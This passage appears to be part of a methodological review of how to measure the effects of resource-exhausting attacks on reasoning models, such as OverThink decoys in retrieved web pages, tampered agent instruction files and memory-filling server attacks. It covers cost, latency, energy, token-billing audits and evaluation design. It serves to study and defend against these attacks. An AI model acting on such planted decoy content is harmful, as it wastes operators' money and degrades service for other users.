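The tokeniser's effect can be small. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared solutions from five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, generating 16 solutions to each problem. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, DeepSeekMath-7B averaged 179 tokens and Qwen2.5-3B averaged 298. When they measured length in characters instead, the relative pattern between models stayed the same, both on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems. They concluded that the differences came from how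 the models solved problems, not from their tokenisers.

This result would be expected from the other measurements. Qwen2.5-3B used 66% more tokens than DeepSeekMath-7B, a larger difference than the 20% to 50% usual between tokenisers on text other than digits and emoji. The solutions were also similar text, since all were English explanations of maths problems. The study compared plots of the two distributions, so it doesn't show how much individual ratios changed. It also predates most work on long reasoning traces and involved no attacks, so it can't show whether the pattern would hold if an attack changed the kind of text.

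### Counts for hidden traces

Converting tokens to characters requires the text, so when a provider hides the trace, the only count available is the one the provider reports. OpenAI lists this count in the usage data returned with each response, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic returns a summary of the reasoning but charges for the full trace, and warns that the billed count will not match the visible text. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, omits the reasoning text by default and provides a summary only on request, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

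Nous Research compared the characters that each model returned with the tokens that the provider billed:

| Models (2025) | Characters returned per billed token | Likely content of the returned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 3 to 3.4 | The full trace |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | Most of the trace |
| Gemini models | About 1 | A condensed version that grows with the trace |
| OpenAI and other Claude models | 0.3 | A summary that does not grow with the trace |

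In the last group, an adversarial trace ten times as long as the clean one could have a summary of the same length, so a researcher who counted summary tokens might conclude that a successful attack had no effect. Gemini's condensed traces would give a better approximation, as long as the provider condensed clean and adversarial traces to the same degree.

The reported counts have problems of their own. Nous Research found that Anthropic's interface sometimes gave the length of the summary as the number of reasoning tokens, and that some other models had more reasoning tokens than total output tokens, which is impossible. Developers have reported further inconsistencies, all with models available in 2025:

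- Saplin, in *Grok 3 API*, found that OpenAI included reasoning tokens in the completion count, while xAI listed them separately. Anyone using the completion count for both would miss xAI's reasoning tokens.
- In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user shows a response with 15 prompt tokens and 18 completion tokens but a total of 175. The other 142 were presumably reasoning.
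- In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, the interface returned the reasoning text but reported zero reasoning tokens.

When the reasoning count failed its checks and the trace was hidden, Nous Research estimated it as

reasoning tokens = completion tokens − (characters in the answer / 3.1)

This works well when the trace is much longer than the answer, but it can seriously distort a length ratio if the clean trace is short. Suppose the answer has 620 characters in both conditions, and the completion count rises from 350 tokens to 2,000. The formula subtracts 200 tokens from each, which leaves 150 and 1,800, a ratio of 12. If the answer contained many digits and averaged two characters per token, it would have 310 tokens, and the reasoning counts would be 40 and 1,690, a ratio of 42.

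A reported count may also include a fixed overhead. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, OpenAI's o4-mini replied "Hello, world!" and the service counted 214 completion tokens, 192 of them for reasoning, which leaves 22 for two words and some punctuation. According to a reply on the same forum, in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, the total may include other generated tokens that the user doesn't see. A fixed overhead pulls the ratio towards 1. With 20 extra tokens on each run, an increase from 60 tokens to 600 would appear as 80 to 620, or 7.75× instead of 10×. The effect almost disappears with longer clean runs.

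OpenAI's reasoning counts may also be rounded. The 192 in this example and the 384 and 5,888 that Kumar and colleagues recorded for their Mars question are all multiples of 64, which would be unlikely by chance. If the service counted in blocks of 64, the average error would be about 32 tokens. That is negligible for a trace of 7,440 tokens, but it is a fifth of o1's clean average of 160 on SQuAD. The true ratio could then be about 58× if the service rounded up, or 39× if it rounded down, rather than the published 46×.

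### Can anyone check the provider's count?

Customers who pay by the token have a stronger reason than researchers to want an independent count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a dishonest provider could overcharge for hidden reasoning. The provider could report more tokens than the model generated, or it could pad the trace with useless text, in which case the count would still be correct.

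If a provider overstated every count by 10%, the error would cancel in the length ratio. Adding a fixed number of tokens to every count would pull the ratio towards 1. Padding that affected only some requests could move it in either direction.

Researchers have proposed several ways to audit hidden token counts. In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third party checks cryptographic fingerprints of the hidden tokens to verify how many there are, and tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the question and answer. In experiments, this method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) trains a model to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer, without access to the trace, so a customer can compare the estimate with the bill.

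Adversarial inputs are a hard case for such estimates. A successful OverThink attack produces a very long trace and a short, normal answer, so the high token count can look like an inflated bill. Unless the estimator detects the planted task in the prompt, it could flag a correct count as an overcharge.

*Token Inflation* (2026) found that a dishonest provider could evade three existing kinds of audit, and argues that a reliable count needs independently verifiable evidence of the computation. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, propose a system to supply such evidence, in which the provider issues a signed receipt for each request and an auditor can later check that the billed tokens match a run of the registered model on that input. In tests with five models, throughput was 94.4% to 107.4% of normal, and the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per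 request. A researcher can't apply it to an existing commercial model without the provider's cooperation.

Even a verified token count doesn't show why the output was long. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines providers that secretly make a model write more, for instance through hidden instructions or further training. Its audit sends pairs of requests that look like ordinary traffic and needs no help from the provider. If a provider changed its hidden instructions between the clean and adversarial runs of an attack study, the length ratio would include the effect of that change even if both token counts were accurate.

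## Does a token ratio show cost, delay and energy use?

OverThink raised o1's average number of reasoning tokens 18-fold, but the cost of a request rose only about 5.8-fold. This is because the customer also pays for the input, which included a long web page, and the attack lengthened the input much less than the reasoning trace. The costs in the table are rounded and use the prices that Kumar and colleagues gave for o1 in February 2025, when output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens.

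| | Clean tokens | Adversarial tokens | Price per million | Clean cost | Adversarial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7,899 | 11,191 | $15 | 11.8¢ | 16.8¢ |
| Reasoning | 751 | 13,555 | $60 | 4.5¢ | 81.3¢ |
| Answer | 102 | 98 | $60 | 0.6¢ | 0.6¢ |
| Total | | | | 17.0¢ | 98.7¢ |

In general, if I is the number of input tokens, O the number of output tokens (reasoning and answer together), p the output price divided by the input price, and asterisks mark the adversarial run, then

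bill ratio = (I* + pO*) / (I + pO)

The result depends on several factors unrelated to the length of the trace, and the table changes them one at a time. The discount for cached input is an assumption.

| Change | Clean bill | Adversarial bill | Bill ratio | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0¢ | 98.7¢ | 5.8× | 82¢ |
| Output costs the same as input | 13.1¢ | 37.3¢ | 2.8× | 24¢ |
| Output costs eight times as much | 22.1¢ | 180.6¢ | 8.2× | 159¢ |
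| Cached input at a tenth of the price, both pages cached | 6.3¢ | 83.6¢ | 13.3× | 77¢ |
| Same discount, only the clean page cached | 6.3¢ | 98.7¢ | 15.7× | 92¢ |
| 100,000 more input tokens in both runs | 167.0¢ | 248.7¢ | 1.5× | 82¢ |

Caching lets a provider reuse earlier calculations for the start of a prompt, up to the first token that differs. An altered page is therefore charged at full price at first, even if the provider had cached the original, and this raises the cost ratio. Long documents lower the ratio because the customer pays for them in both runs.

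### Added tokens are a simpler measure of loss

Adding 100,000 input tokens to both runs lowered the bill ratio from 5.8× to 1.5×, but the attack still cost the customer 82 cents. The number of tokens an attack adds is therefore a simpler measure of wasted money than a ratio, because multiplying it by the price per token gives the loss.

In the larger tests on o1, at the same prices, cost rose 33-fold on SQuAD's short passages, where the length ratio was 46×, and 3.7-fold on FreshQA's long web pages, where it was 13×. But the added cost per question was almost the same, at 44 cents on SQuAD and 40 cents on FreshQA, because the attack added a similar number of tokens on both.

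A large ratio can add little cost if the clean response is very short. An attack that lengthens a response from 200 tokens to 2,000 has a ratio of 10, but at $10 per million output tokens, the extra tokens cost less than two cents. An agent that normally generates 500,000 tokens over a long task and 600,000 under attack has a ratio of only 1.2, but the extra tokens cost a dollar.

Customers can also pay for the same token several times when they use an agent. If an attack adds 1,000 tokens at the first of 50 steps and the agent keeps them in its context, the customer pays for them again as input at each of the other 49 steps. If input tokens are a quarter of the price of output tokens, this costs as much as another 12,250 output tokens, though caching would reduce the amount.

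A ratio of reasoning tokens can also leave out the cost of extra output, as 2026 tests on coding agents by Kumar and colleagues show. With a tampered instruction file, reasoning tokens rose 12.7-fold for OpenCode, running Kimi K2.6, but only 2.8-fold for Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5. OpenCode used 8,453 more reasoning tokens and 207 more output tokens. Claude Code used only 397 more reasoning tokens but 8,050 more output tokens, as it wrote extra files to solve the decoy. The two agents therefore wasted about the same number of tokens, although OpenCode's ratio was more than four times Claude Code's.

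Comparing costs between models also requires their prices. In the same revision, GPT-5 generated about 3,600 tokens under attack and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, about 3,900. Those traces cost 3.6 and 19.5 cents at the output prices Kumar and colleagues quote, $10 and $50 per million tokens.

### How long does one user wait?

For a single request, a simple approximation is

response time = wait for the first token + number of tokens × time per token

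In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured an average initial wait of 0.15 seconds, then 35 milliseconds per token, for the open model Qwen3-8B on a server that was not under attack. At that rate, 400 tokens take 14 seconds and 6,000 take 209, so the time grows by almost the same factor as the length. If the application first spends ten seconds fetching documents, the times become 24 and 219 seconds, and the ratio of the times falls from 15 to 9. When a model's trace is hidden, users wait through the whole increase before seeing the first word of the answer.

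For very long traces, generation time can grow faster than the number of tokens. To generate each token, the server reads the key-value cache, which stores calculations for all the earlier text. *ReasoningBomb* describes the time per token as growing roughly linearly with the combined length of the prompt and output.

A token ratio can overstate the increase in delay when a model uses a faster decoding method. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, which works best on predictable text. Suppose one pass confirms an average of 1.5 tokens in a clean trace and three in a repetitive adversarial one. If the trace grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, the number of passes would rise from 667 to 3,333, a factor of 5 instead of 10.

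### Length, time and energy measured together

Si and colleagues measured all three in their Excessive Reasoning Attack, using two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two sets of maths problems. They ran each model with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) and with random sampling. The table shows the ratios calculated from their averages.

| Model, problems and decoding | Reasoning tokens | All output tokens | Time | Energy |
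|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K, greedy | 3.3× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| Llama 8B, ORCA, greedy | 4.6× | 2.9× | 3.2× | 3.6× |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K, greedy | 9.1× | 3.6× | 3.6× | 3.2× |
| Qwen 7B, ORCA, greedy | 3.8× | 2.6× | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K, sampling | 3.0× | 2.2× | 2.9× | 2.8× |
| Llama 8B, ORCA, sampling | 3.5× | 2.4× | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K, sampling | 8.4× | 3.5× | **9.3×** | 4.2× |
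| Qwen 7B, ORCA, sampling | 4.2× | 2.5× | 3.4× | 2.6× |

The paper's headline increase of 3× to 9× counts only reasoning tokens. For Qwen on GSM8K with greedy decoding, reasoning grew from 169 tokens to 1,531, but the answer shrank from 310 to 193. Total output therefore grew by a factor of 3.6, and so did the time taken. Estimating the delay from the reasoning ratio would have given 9×.

With greedy decoding, time rose nearly in proportion to total output length. Energy use was less closely proportional, but some of the difference is probably noise. Two of the comparison prompts for Qwen on ORCA led to almost the same output length (750 and 752 tokens) and time (18.4 and 18.7 seconds), yet one used 15% more energy than the other. The energy figures cover only the graphics processor, not the rest of the server or its cooling.

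With sampling, the link between length and time was much weaker. In the most extreme case, output grew 3.5-fold and time 9.3-fold. The paper doesn't explain why. The software may have generated several samples together and waited for the longest to finish, in which case the time would depend on the longest response instead of the average one.

### How much capacity do other users lose?

A commercial server handles many requests at once, so a long response doesn't necessarily delay other users. In older systems, a group of requests started together, and the next group waited until the longest had finished. Current servers mostly use continuous batching, which lets a new request start as soon as any other finishes. A very long response then occupies one place in the batch while the server processes shorter requests in the others.

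Wang and colleagues measured how much LoopLLM, an attack that causes repetitive output, delays ordinary users. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were adversarial, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token, and each token took about 7% longer. They conclude that attacks on length are largely ineffective against modern servers.

Their main results show that this depends on memory. Each running response has a key-value cache that takes up more memory with every token. When the memory is full, new requests wait, and the server may pause running ones and later repeat some of the work. The table shows what happened to ordinary users of Qwen3-8B. The last row shows an attack that Wang and colleagues designed to fill the server's memory.

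| Attack | Attack requests | Price of the attack's tokens | Average wait for first token | Time per token | Paused responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.15 s | 35 ms | 0 |
| Engorgio | 4,613 | $1.18 | 0.12 s | 48 ms | 0 |
| ExtendAttack | 529 | $0.92 | 0.85 s | 80 ms | 538 |
| LoopLLM | 295 | $0.80 | 1.80 s | 114 ms | 1,104 |
| Memory attack | 73 | $0.42 | 35.95 s | 182 ms | 524 |

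Other users waited less when the attack's tokens cost more. LoopLLM barely affected the wait in the first test but made it 12 times as long in this one. Under the memory attack, an ordinary 400-token response would take about 109 seconds instead of 14, nearly eight times as long, even though its length ratio is exactly 1.

*ReasoningBomb* measured lost capacity in a simulation with one model on eight processors. With a token limit of 32,000, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but used 64.3% of the computing time, and the server completed 4.28 ordinary requests per minute instead of 8.52. With a limit of 4,000, malicious requests used 27.4% of the computing time. These figures probably overstate the loss on a commercial server because the simulation handled one request at a time. The simulation also used only ten malicious prompts.

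Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claims in *ThinkTrap*, for which they searched for short prompts that cause very long outputs. They report that five such requests per minute could make a service up to 100 times slower and cut its throughput to 1% of normal. They measured this on a private server with 16 Ascend processors. On commercial models, they measured only output length, capped at 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show that the attack would slow a commercial service as much.

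In a second test, Li and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards from 2018. They sent ten adversarial prompts per minute, each of which caused about four minutes of computation. Memory use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 GB to 8 GB after 80 prompts, and many requests then failed or timed out.

They also repeated the test with lower token limits. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the service slowed almost as much as with the original limit of 32,768, which is 32 times higher. It still slowed clearly at 256 tokens and was stable only at 128. At both 1,024 and 32,768, requests probably arrived faster than this small server could finish them, so the queue kept growing. Ordinary requests with equally long outputs would presumably have overloaded it too.

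Scheduling can also protect other users without shortening the adversarial responses. On a larger server, Li and colleagues let each request generate about 1,024 tokens at a time before rejoining the queue. This kept the service running under a single attacker, but it slowed legitimate requests that needed long outputs, and several attackers at once could still congest the queue.

### Who bears the cost?

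The right measure depends on who pays for the extra tokens:

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Most relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| User pays per token | User | Added cost per request |
| Application pays per token and charges users a flat fee or nothing | Application | Added cost across all affected requests |
| Model provider sells a flat subscription | Provider | Computing time and lost capacity |
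| Company runs its own model | Company | Computing time, energy and extra hardware |
| Shared server runs out of capacity | Other users | Waiting time and failed requests |

OverThink mainly targets the application. If a popular page contains the decoy, the loss is the added cost per request multiplied by the number of requests that retrieve the page. An added cost of 82 cents per request comes to $8,200 over 10,000 requests, whatever the token ratio.

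A provider that charges per token receives payment for the extra output, so it may lose nothing unless its servers are full. Under a flat subscription, it receives no extra payment. *ReasoningBomb* approximates the provider's cost as a fixed amount per token, the same for input and output. For the o1 example, this would give a cost ratio of 2.8×. The true ratio is probably higher, because a server can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate output tokens one at a time.

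### Why token counts are still useful

Delay and energy reflect the harm more directly than token counts do, but they are hard to compare between studies. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 took about 26 milliseconds per token on an A100 processor in greedy runs by Si and colleagues, and 38 milliseconds on an L40S in tests by Wang and colleagues. Switching to sampling on the same A100 raised the time to about 90 milliseconds. At these rates, a 1,000-token response could take 26, 38 or 90 seconds.

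Dividing the adversarial time by the clean time removes some of the difference between machines, but not the effects of server load or software settings. A researcher who repeats a token count on different hardware should get a similar result if the model and its settings are the same. If a study publishes input, reasoning and answer tokens separately, anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change, which isn't possible from a dollar figure or a ratio alone.

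## Which other measures should accompany a length ratio?

The measures that should accompany a length ratio depend on what the study claims. The ratio is strong evidence that an attack makes a model use more tokens, but weak evidence that it disturbs the model's reasoning or harms anyone.

| Claim | Necessary measures | Optional measures |
|---|---|---|
| The attack uses more resources | Token counts for both inputs, share of runs that reach the token limit, rerun baseline if the ratio is small | Accuracy, content of the trace, and money, time or energy unless the claim names them |
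| The attack disturbs reasoning | Correctness on both inputs, control inputs, a sample of traces | Length ratio, cost |
| The attack harms users | Correct, wrong and missing answers on both inputs, added delay or cost per request | Length ratio, content of the trace |

Two of the three claims don't require a length ratio, because an attack can cause wrong answers without changing the length. A claim about resources doesn't require measuring accuracy unless the attack is also supposed to leave the answer unchanged, as with OverThink.

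Even the amount of redundant text does not reliably predict how much accuracy a model loses. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled 16 traces per question from six models and estimated how accuracy changed as each trace grew. Depending on the model, 41.1% to 74.4% of the length was redundant and accuracy fell 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points from its peak, but the models with more redundant text did not necessarily lose more accuracy.

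### A joint outcome table

Suppose a model answers 100 problems correctly on clean inputs, using 1,000 tokens for each. The table shows the results on the same problems under attack, with a token limit of 8,000. "Shorter" means a length ratio below 0.5, and "longer" means a ratio above 2.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Similar | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
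| Longer | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Cut off | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

If the similar responses still take 1,000 tokens, the longer ones 3,000 and the ones that end early 200, the ratio of means is 2.56. Accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. A paper that reported only these two figures would not show how they are connected. In the table, 30 problems got longer responses that were still correct, 25 got longer responses that were wrong, and 5 got shorter responses that were wrong.

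Suppose instead that all 45 longer responses were correct and the 15 wrong answers came from responses of similar length. The ratio of means, the exceedance rate and the accuracy would be the same. But an operator who checked every response of more than twice the usual length would catch all 15 wrong answers in the first case and none in the second.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered graduate-level science questions with different token budgets. Its accuracy was almost the same at 8,000 tokens (54.8%) as at 12,000 (54.9%), but the number of answers that flipped from right to wrong, divided by the number that flipped from wrong to right, rose from 0.93 to 1.67. These flips can't simply be changes since the previous budget, because a ratio above 1 would then mean that accuracy had fallen,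 and accuracy was still rising at 10,000 tokens, where the ratio was 1.18.

Most models get some clean problems wrong. These problems need a separate table because an attack can also turn wrong answers into right ones. If each problem is run several times, each run can count as a fraction of a problem. Filling in the same table for reruns of the clean inputs shows how many problems would change category by chance.

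Some studies also need more answer categories, such as refusal. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) tested nine models on requests that tend to produce very long outputs, and labelled refusals separately from length. On some requests, several models wrote almost to the 5,000-token limit even in responses labelled as refusals, so a refusal can belong in any row of the table.

A length ratio should also be accompanied by separate counts of full and partial answers. Feiglin and colleagues asked models to be concise on ordinary prompts, which cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average response from 647 tokens to 51. The share of full answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%, while the share of partial answers rose from 6.5% to 44.0%. If partial answers had been accepted as full ones, the measured drop would have been only from 99.7% to 98.8%.

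### OckBench

A table with twelve cells is hard to rank, so researchers often combine accuracy and tokens in a single score. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, compare models this way on 200 maths, coding and science problems, without any attack. They first ran a varied set of models on a larger pool and kept problems with an average accuracy between 10% and 90%. From these they chose the problems on which token counts differed most between models. The score is

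OckScore = accuracy in % − 10 × ln(T / 10,000 + 1)

where T is the average number of output tokens, including the reasoning. Doubling a long response costs up to 6.9 points. The table shows some results from the 2026 version of the leaderboard, with the cost of the output for all 200 problems.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 | 82.2 |
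| GPT-5.5, extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 26.0% | 260 | $1.60 | 25.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.5% | 57,346 | $13.20 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | $3.50 | −3.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for about the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can miss a large difference in token use. This gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary problems because of how Du and colleagues selected theirs. But the DeepSeek run cost half as much as the GPT-5.4 run, so the 19-point difference in score does not reflect what the runs cost.

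The weight of 10 is a judgement. Du and colleagues chose it partly because it usually ranks newer and larger models above older and smaller ones, so the score can't be independent evidence that those models are better. The ranking changes little for weights between 5 and 15 but considerably at 25. Qwen3.5-9B, at the bottom of the table, solved more than a fifth of the problems but scored below zero, which is lower than the 0 a model would get for returning nothing.

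Leaving failed runs out of the average length can also distort the score. Du and colleagues do this, although they count runs that end in an error as wrong. At high effort, GPT-5.4 averaged only 659 tokens on maths, compared with 4,646 at low effort. Its averages for the three subjects are consistent with its overall average if about 18 of the 100 maths runs, and no others, were left out. If those runs were long, the true maths average is higher. An attack that caused time-outs could make responses look shorter in the same way.

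### Different failures with the same score

The Accuracy-Efficiency Score, which *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, compares a model's length and accuracy with a baseline. If the baseline is the clean run, r is the ratio of means and d is the relative change in accuracy, then

score = (1 − r) + 3d if accuracy rises or stays the same

score = (1 − r) − 5|d| if accuracy falls

*APR* (2026) explains that the larger weight on losses is meant to put accuracy first. Consider three attacks on a model that answers everything correctly on clean inputs:

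- The first doubles the length and leaves accuracy at 100%, so the score is (1 − 2) − 0 = −1.
- The second leaves the length unchanged and lowers accuracy to 80%, so the score is 0 − 5 × 0.2 = −1.
- The third makes the model stop early, which cuts the length by 80% and lowers accuracy to 84%. The score is 0.8 − 5 × 0.16 = 0, the same as with no attack.

The first attack wastes tokens, the second causes wrong answers, and the third deprives 16 in every 100 users of a correct answer without changing the score. However, the score was designed for methods that deliberately shorten reasoning, where using fewer tokens is a benefit.

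Real models show a similar pattern on OckBench. GPT-5.5 without reasoning and MiniMax-M2.5 have nearly equal scores, even though GPT-5.5 uses very few tokens and fails three-quarters of the problems, while MiniMax-M2.5 solves far more of them with very long answers.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines results from easy and hard problems. On easy problems, a correct answer that uses n reasoning tokens gets a credit of 1 − n/1,000, or zero if n exceeds 1,000. The final score is 2xy / (x + y), where x is the average credit on easy problems and y is the accuracy on hard ones. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B got 16.3% on easy problems and 47.7% on hard ones, for a final score of 24.3. With reasoning switched off, it got 95.8% and 14.0%, for nearly the same final score, 24.5.

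*EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Accuracy-Efficiency Score for its hand-picked weights and proposes a smoother formula that uses the odds of a correct answer, A / (1 − A), where A is the accuracy. This formula is undefined for the joint table above, where the clean accuracy of 100% makes the denominator zero. Like any formula with one output, it can also give two different failures the same score.

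### The case for one number

A single score is practical because a leaderboard has to rank models, and a program that trains a model or searches for attacks needs one quantity to maximise. If a study gives only separate figures, readers will weigh them against each other anyway, without stating the weights. Aggarwal and colleagues add that thinking too much and thinking too little are parts of one problem. Their formula gives a score close to the lower of its two parts, so a model can't score high by doing well on only one.

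A paper can report a combined score alongside its components, as Du and colleagues do by publishing accuracy and token counts beside every OckScore. An optimiser can also maximise one quantity while holding another fixed. OverThink's objective, for example, counts length only where the answer stays the same.

An operator who knows the real costs can use them as weights. Suppose each lost answer in the joint table costs $2 to correct and output tokens cost $10 per million. The 30 lost answers then cost $60 and the 156,000 added tokens cost $1.56, so the length ratio hardly matters to this operator.

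Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a score that readers can take apart again. It is the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens:

efficiency = 1,000 × completion rate × accuracy among completed runs / average tokens

A run counts as completed unless the token limit cuts it off. In the joint table, efficiency falls from 1.00 to 0.27, which is the product of three factors: 0.90 from the completion rate, 0.78 from accuracy among completed runs, and 1 / 2.56 from length.

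Kaiser and colleagues used this method to compare 25 models on a logic benchmark. Compared with o3, many models lost efficiency mainly through wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash lost it mainly because the token limit cut off their responses. The method still misses some effects of attacks, because it counts the five responses that stopped early without an answer as completed and wrong.

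### DNR Bench

A length ratio and the joint outcome table both need a clean version of each adversarial input. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) doesn't, because it uses prompts that should need little or no reasoning, so a long response is itself a failure. The 150 prompts include questions about documents that don't exist, maths problems with contradictory figures, and questions that lack the necessary information. The right response is usually a short statement that there is no answer.

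The main measure is the share of correct responses within 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% in four of the five categories and 4% in the fifth. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored between 16% and 100%. One response from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 identified a contradiction in a recipe problem early on but still ran to more than 29,000 tokens.

This design needs no matched pairs, and a very short clean trace can't inflate the result. It can also detect a model that reasons too much even on clean inputs, which a length ratio would miss.

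Without a clean version of each prompt, researchers can't tell which feature of the prompt caused the extra reasoning. They also have to decide what length counts as too long. The 1,000-token limit combines length and accuracy in one figure, so a score of 0% could mean that answers were wrong or that they came after the limit. When given instructions on how to handle such prompts and no token limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on average than GPT-4o, which suggests that many of their correct answers came after the first 1,000 tokens.

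Bamgbose and colleagues also report that reasoning models generated up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary. "Necessary" here means the number GPT-4o generated, so the figure is not a length ratio. GPT-4o is a doubtful standard because it answered only 16% of the maths prompts correctly.

The evidence that the prompts are easy is a small test in which the researchers' colleagues answered five prompts per category. They were right 82% of the time on average and usually wrote 20 words or fewer. The researchers chose their first prompts partly because models did badly on them, so the results don't show how often the same models overthink ordinary questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

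### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from web pages, and the company wants to know whether tampered pages can make the assistant waste tokens or give worse answers.

1. The company writes down its claims before the test: tampered pages at least double the average number of reasoning tokens, and they lower accuracy by more than five percentage points. It also fixes the thresholds for the joint table, using a few clean reruns to check that ratios above 2 or below 0.5 are rare by chance.
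2. It chooses 100 questions that resemble its real traffic. Each has a clean page, a control page with harmless added text of the same length, and a tampered page. If the company had to search for an effective attack, it used other questions for that.
3. It sets the same model version, reasoning effort and token limit for all three conditions. The limit should be high enough that clean runs almost never reach it.
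4. It runs every page five times in random order, which makes 1,500 runs. The five clean runs of each question also supply the rerun baseline. If the averages are 1,000 tokens on clean pages, 1,200 on control pages and 2,560 on tampered ones, the output comes to about 2.4 million tokens, or $24 at $10 per million.
5. For each run, it records the input, reasoning and answer tokens, the time taken, and whether the model stopped by itself, reached the limit or returned an error. It keeps failed runs in the data.
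6. A grader that doesn't know which page the model saw marks each answer as correct, partial, wrong, refused or missing. A person checks a sample from every category. In the DNR Bench study, the judge model agreed with human labels on 87.3% of the successful responses but only 70.3% of the unsuccessful ones, so an overall agreement rate can hide errors where they matter most.
7. Someone reads about ten randomly chosen traces from each occupied cell of the joint table. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* suggests two useful questions: whether the extra text still serves the original task, and whether the model is still on course to stop. Choosing the traces at random avoids a report built on the strangest examples.
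8. The company publishes the average token counts, the added tokens and the length ratio together, with confidence intervals, the joint table and the result for each claim it wrote down. If possible, it also releases the counts for every run.

When visible traces are long, a compression ratio is a quick check that can supplement reading them. Kaiser and colleagues compress each trace with an ordinary file-compression program and divide the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low ratio is a sign of repetition. The ratio doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct or relevant.

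### Hidden traces and small budgets

If the provider hides the trace, only step 7 becomes impossible. Token counts, endings and answers are still available, and the efficiency score of Kaiser and colleagues requires nothing else. On their logic benchmark, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy (76% and 75%), but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini averaged 14,416. Without the trace, researchers can still claim that an attack added tokens or changed answers, and they can use the control pages to check whether the content of the tampering mattered.

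A test with only a few questions can reveal a tenfold increase in length, but it can't show that accuracy is unharmed. In several of OverThink's five-question tests, o1 answered every question correctly, but five successes out of five are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 successes out of 100, the upper limit is 3%.

Kaiser and colleagues cut their data from 100 problems per difficulty setting to 10 to check how much their results depended on sample size. The efficiency score typically changed by only 2.0%, and the models kept nearly the same order. But the smaller sample still had about 1,400 problems per model, so this result doesn't justify a test with 20 problems.

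With a budget for 200 runs, the company could test 80 questions once on the clean page and once on the tampered page, then rerun 40 of them on the clean page. This would give a reasonable estimate of the average effect and a rough rerun baseline, but little information about any single question.

If some measures have to be dropped, energy measurements and combined scores should go first, because energy rarely changes the conclusion and anyone can calculate a combined score later from the published counts. Extra models and attack variants should go next, since one well-measured comparison is more useful than six noisy ones. The company could then drop the trace samples and control pages if it claims only that tampered pages increase token use, but not if it claims that they disturb the reasoning. Token counts and the reason each run ended take almost no effort to record, so there is little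 reason to omit them. Grading answers takes more work, but it should stay in any study that mentions users or reasoning.
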